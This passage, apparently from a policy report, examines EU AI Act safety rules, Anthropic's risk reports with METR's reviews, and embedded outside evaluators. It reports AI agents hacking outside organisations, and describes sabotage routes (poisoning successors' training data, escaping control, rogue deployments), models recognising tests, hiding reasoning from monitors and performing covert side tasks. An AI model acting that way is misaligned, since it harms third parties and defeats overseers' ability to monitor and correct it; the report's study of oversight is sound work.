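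Anthropic's current policy no longer commits it to pausing if competitors do not pause. The Code, which Anthropic has signed, contains no such exception. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because a company could argue that its model is acceptable because it adds little to a risk that other available models already pose. The AI Office would have to decide whether to challenge that argument.

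### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain a "detailed justification" for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold".

For example, a company might justify a release partly because its monitors can read the model's chain of thought. It would then have to state that this argument fails if the written reasoning stops reliably reflecting what the model is doing. If UK AISI's tests later showed this happening, the company would have to update the report. The Code gives reasoning that has become less legible to humans as an example of information the AI Office may need.

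The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the company cannot show only flattering examples. The AI Office can ask for more. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, describe the limitations of its safeguards, and say how it decided to proceed.

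The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim version with its justification, but that version does not have to include the detailed test results. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the main evidence for its safety.

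The company must update the report if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new testing method that casts doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

### Outside evaluation and monitoring after release

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for systemic risks. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them adequate access, including to versions with few safeguards where appropriate, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

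A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed or one that was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must raise no materially different risk scenarios. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This prevents the company from treating a shortage of evaluators as evidence that the model is safe, but the company still decides how much weight to give the uncertainty.

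After release, the company monitors the model using sources such as user feedback and usage logs. It must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought if available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. Some independent findings should therefore reach the public even if the Model Report is not published.

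### Reporting serious incidents

If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company has to send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns of the model's involvement.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
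| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It must record which required information it does not yet have and update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report that includes an analysis of the causes. A developer that cannot explain its model's behaviour can therefore meet the first deadline by reporting what happened and what it does not know. SB 53 would not usually cover a cyberattack that injured nobody.

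The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

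If the researchers are right but the attempts failed, the incident might count only as a near miss, for which the Code does not require a separate incident report. But a near miss can require the company to update its Model Report, so the AI Office might still learn about it.

### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, and the Model Report too unless national security law requires redactions. Companies have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. They do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

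Companies can be more candid in confidential reports, and the AI Office can compare several reports and notice that one company has used a much smaller safety margin. But outsiders lose the chance to find mistakes the way the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If a similar conflict appeared only in a Model Report, the AI Office would have to find it, and someone injured by the model would have no right under the Code to read the report.

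Outsiders can now alert the regulator, the AI Office, through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These channels help most when someone already knows about a problem.

### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the Safety and Security chapter. xAI signed only that chapter and objected to the Code's copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

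A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing therefore makes compliance more predictable, but it commits a company to detailed measures that Meta does not think the Act requires.

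### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

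The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The amendments would mainly postpone separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and would not postpone enforcement of the systemic-risk duties. The AI Office's first questions to providers still concerned the same article of the Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered how some leading developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A provider that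 does not answer gets another request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

At a briefing in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. Press and legal coverage up to early December described questions and investigations, but no fine or recall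 under these rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If this exclusion applies to an unreleased model that escapes during a test, the Commission may have no case under the Act, even though signatories of the Code promised to manage risks throughout development. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but that developers might not have to report similar incidents in future. The exclusion is much easier to justify for a research prototype that stays in the laboratory than for an unreleased agent that can attack other people's computers.

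### Are the requirements too vague?

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis in the text. The Code repeatedly requires "appropriate" measures, which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition gives a company little help in deciding whether its measures are enough. The Code also requires many tests to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so the standard rises as research advances. A company could spend heavily on compliance and still not know whether the AI Office would accept its safety margin.

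The number of companies that carry this burden may also grow. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting said they had written the chapter for about five to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

Supporters can point out that the Code is more precise than the law it interprets. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, credits it with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. The incident deadlines, the five random samples and the 20 days for evaluators are easy to check. The European Commission has also started to clarify some of the other requirements. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in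 October, interprets the rules on who inside a company should be responsible for risk and includes a detailed checklist.

A checklist works well for company governance because other industries have experience with it. Nobody has comparable experience measuring whether a model might evade human control, so a fixed numerical limit for that risk would be largely a guess. The AI Office could still reduce the uncertainty by publishing anonymised examples of justifications it has accepted or rejected.

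### Do companies still judge themselves?

Critics on the other side say the Code leaves companies with too much control. The company defines its own risk tiers, sets the safety margin, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether its model is safe enough to sell. As with the Seoul commitments, a company that sets lenient limits could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

The company must defend these choices to a regulator that can demand more evidence, test the model itself and order the company to act. Under the voluntary commitments, a company could ignore questions about its thresholds. The company must also state its reasons before it knows how the release will turn out, which makes it harder to invent a better justification after an accident.

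How much this matters depends on whether the AI Office can find weaknesses in a company's argument. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100, and had warned that the Commission's pay and hiring procedures would make it hard to recruit the people it needed. A small team may be able to examine a few models closely, but it will struggle to do so before release when companies put out new models every few weeks and can submit the Model Report after a model is released.

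## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

The EU's AI Office receives developers' Model Reports in confidence. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports, which make similar arguments about its own models. METR, a nonprofit that also tracks companies' safety frameworks, has read private versions of these reports and published reviews of them. In November 2026, it emerged that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research.

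### The parts of a risk report

Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 deals separately with misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. For each threat, Anthropic describes how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, presents evidence on whether its current models could or would do so, and gives an overall rating such as "low".

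The argument about misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic breaks it into eight main claims, most of which include a likelihood. For example, it claims that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general without Anthropic knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also claims to have considered enough kinds of threat. A list of limitations and the overall rating follow.

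A critic can use this layout to find the step that seems weakest. For example, Anthropic supports its conclusion of "very unlikely" with four claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each claim supports at most "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons. But if earlier models also recognised their tests, the experience with those models and the tests of the new ones share a weakness, and together they provide less support than they seem to.

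The likelihood words also need numbers. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. For that reader, the chance that hidden misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. Another reader might take the words to mean 5% and 55%, which makes the chance 5% × 45%, or about 2.3%. Both are normal readings of the words, but the second risk is more than seven times the first.

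### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. It covered sabotage, meaning a model's autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not fully negligible.

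Anthropic considered nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or escaping and operating by itself. It argued that all nine were less likely for three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

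According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a higher threshold for autonomy. METR interviewed key employees and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its review would rely on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR followed up on some of the answers but could not publish Anthropic's responses to the checklist. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of those responses, which depended on Anthropic answering truthfully.

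METR agreed with the overall rating, with Anthropic's conclusions about all nine routes, and with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable. It mostly agreed with the other two claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it in the chain of thought. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it led to significant sabotage risk.

Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's criticisms. The revisions improved the report, but readers could no longer tell how many problems the original had. In 2026 METR reviewed the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports separately and told readers to rely on its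 review of the original.

Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages from the public version that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR checked whether these reasons were accurate, whether they outweighed the public's interest, and whether any removed passage affected its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The public report then said that Anthropic had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods, but did not include the estimate itself.

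### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. It covers eight routes to a catastrophe and makes four general claims. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers read the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had more doubts about the argument than before.

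Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR accepted the first claim but marked itself "Uncertain" on the second, which limits how reassuring the first can be. METR expected models to recognise that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

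METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR also wanted Anthropic to make more predictions that could be proven wrong, such as which kinds of long tasks the model would fail.

Private answers from Anthropic changed several of METR's judgements. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR had a significant concern about this evidence. Anthropic then told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of environments, but that people had checked these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced its concern to minor.

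Opus 4.6 had scored well on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

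The public version had five redactions. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four, though METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR thought it should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have disclosed part of one with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

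METR also said its confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. A reviewer can properly use later evidence to estimate a risk, but that evidence cannot show that the developer had good enough grounds for releasing the model at the time.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic also published the first report under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy that month. In one section, it argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field.

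METR (2026) agreed with this rating but said that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". The report relied on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, unsuitable framing and answer options that were too coarse. Its own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. A single answer matters in a small survey. With 16 participants, as in the survey behind the Opus 4.6 system card, each answer is about 6% of the total.

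METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on models that fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before that point and create some of the same danger. A similar issue later arose in the dispute over the August report.

METR would probably have rejected the rating if it had been forced to rely on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. METR published the review in May 2026, when Anthropic expected to revise the report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

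### Higher ratings in August 2026

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and assessed the risks as of 15 July. It covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2. The model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but had not been through all the tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it was less certain. Without that explanation, "low" could suggest that Anthropic had found the models to be more dangerous.

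The company also corrected its February rating for chemical and biological weapons. For 11 months, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests had not worked on the platforms where contractors help train its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The fault also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic, so Anthropic had to use Claude Sonnet 5 to search the old conversations. Staff then read 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from the company's own teams or deliberate testing, plus 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

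Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", partly because the first report had never considered these platforms as a source of risk. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The February report had given a confident rating despite omitting these platforms, and an outside reviewer might also have missed the omission, since the fault was in Anthropic's own software.

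Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model generally endorsed the section but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident instead of publishing an abstract version, and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They gave outsiders useful information about the company, but a Claude model's review of claims about Claude models is not independent, as the model acknowledged.

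The commentator Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such documents but welcomed them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Outsiders still cannot tell what Anthropic left out. By August, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, had not used its new power to demand an outside review of the reports.

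METR reviewed the report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had to trust its account of the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

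### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. The post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". If models help build their successors faster, the company and everyone else have less time to test each one and prepare for the next. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production software. Models had also reached the top of the scale on the company's clearest tests of research ability, so those tests had stopped showing improvements.

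Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

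METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These opinions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to come before the danger becomes serious. METR had seen the private report and extensive other data from inside the company, but according to Brinsa it had not tried the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records for facts about them.

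Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, because its central estimate was below two and it had a reason to think the true figure was lower still. But the sentence would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.5. Suppose estimates of this kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. An estimate of 1.5 leaves about a 5% chance that the true figure is above two, compared with 46% for an estimate of 1.97. If Anthropic lowered the estimate to 1.85 to allow for its suspicion that it was too high, the chance would still be 31%. A reader of the public report could not tell whether the company was probably well below its threshold or so close that it might already have crossed it.

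If Anthropic had applied a safety margin like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, it would have treated so close a result more cautiously. Any margin above about 1.5% would have taken METR's figure of 1.97 past two.

METR published its review 12 weeks after the public report, and Anthropic kept developing new models in the meantime. On the same day as the review, METR published a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team behind it judged that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading the assessment, wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. But research can also speed up for other reasons, such as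 hiring, so a doubling in overall speed does not by itself show that AI alone doubled it.

### Anthropic's reasons

In the private report, Anthropic judged that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is the closest thing to an explanation for its public wording. On that view, "not yet by a factor of 2" was its best judgement, and saying the threshold had been crossed would have been an overstatement. Publishing a figure like 1.97 may also give a false impression of precision, because the estimate depends on imperfect indicators and on staff's opinions about what research would have been like without AI.

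Anthropic gave a different reason for redacting evidence from METR's separate assessment of research speed, saying that the confidential information could help other AI developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

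This argument has some force for a company that considers faster AI development dangerous. If Anthropic published a method that doubled its research speed, rivals might copy it, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive matters. The argument applies much better to research methods than to the statement that AI had made research roughly twice as fast. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review but let METR publish its opinion that the company might have crossed the threshold, so by November, at least, Anthropic evidently did not consider that opinion too sensitive for the public.

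### A norm for estimates and ranges

A reporting norm could require a developer to give its central estimate, a plausible range and the chance that it has crossed any relevant threshold, and to say whether it suspects the estimate is too high or too low. Anthropic could have met most of this requirement in August with two sentences: "We estimate that AI has made our research slightly less than twice as fast, and we think this is more likely too high than too low. However, it is plausible that the true factor is above two." These sentences disclose no research methods and almost repeat what the company had written privately.

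Exact numbers are not always possible. In METR's separate assessment, most of the team thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Reporting a range that wide is still useful because readers then know not to rely on the central figure. If even a range would be guesswork, a developer could define what it means by words such as "unlikely" and explain why it cannot be more precise.

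Under the good-faith exception in California's SB 53, an honest range with its reasons should be easier to defend than a confident statement that omits a known doubt, so developers would have less reason to fear that detailed estimates will expose them to lawsuits if they turn out to be wrong. A company could also choose a very wide range to avoid ever being wrong, which is a harder problem. Reviewers could discourage this by comparing a developer's past ranges with what later happened, and by checking whether its public and private estimates match.

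METR's earlier reviews suggest two further requirements. In 2025 it asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence were wrong. In 2026 it pointed out that Anthropic had never said what kind of misaligned behaviour, or roughly how much of it, would be a sign of dangerous goals. A company that states this before seeing the results will find it harder to explain away bad ones.

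A developer that cannot publish an estimate should still say whether it is far below the threshold, close to it or above it, and an outside reviewer who has seen the figure can confirm that. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it kept its effective-compute estimate secret but told readers that METR had seen it. In August 2026, saying that the estimate was "close to" the threshold would have removed most of the disagreement.

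## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could tell readers how close Anthropic's estimate was to two only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access to its internal systems similar to what its own staff have. A month later OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. These assessors, known as embedded evaluators, can check claims that the public cannot, but the public has to trust them, and they depend on the company for continued access.

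### Why outsiders want to be inside

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information. Some would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

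Under the older practice, outsiders tested a finished model shortly before its release. To assess how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text. Readers of that summary in September 2026 could not tell what Anthropic had changed.

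Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests come too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and nobody can learn about those by questioning the model. Apollo's final reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Working inside the company does not prevent this, but it can let evaluators read records of ordinary internal use, when the model has less reason to think anyone is testing it.

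### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

METR tried a deeper kind of assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

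METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one that would withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The conclusion covered the period up to 16 March, and METR published it about two months later, on 19 May.

The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR called this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR disclosing that it had left. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end but not whether any others left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report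 on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

The companies' right to leave can also influence a report when none of them uses it, because the evaluator has a reason to keep them all in. METR said that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions, including which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions in the text only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

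### The fight over publication

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), outside experts replied within days with a letter that listed conditions for the arrangement and was backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

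Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that the findings could expose trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

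Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings, but the company kept the power to require some redactions. These terms do not necessarily apply to Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

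OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators for several pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
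| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Control of the report | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can seek them for confidential information |
| Saying that redactions mattered | METR can do so | Apollo Research and Transluce can do so |

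### What each evaluator can do at OpenAI

Apollo Research has the broadest of the four assignments. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's attempts to align and control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims the team will assess: that training did not reward this subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

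A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the logs. If it found no record and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule helps keep mistaken or careless remarks out of Apollo's reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

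Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, and to selected internal tests, safety documents and training transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI grants and which it refuses.

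At least one of the models Transluce will examine is used only inside OpenAI, and the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing any results about it. The public report could therefore omit a fault in a model like the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with power over the company will see them. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and outsiders will not know what it was told about unreleased models.

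METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings. This looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz.

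Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily letting in capable critics, but finds that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI may still widen that access, since it and Transluce intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

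### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators usually want more access, and companies resist because it can expose trade secrets and private data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what deeper access adds to an audit. The paper simulates the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, trained to detect a particular problem in another model.

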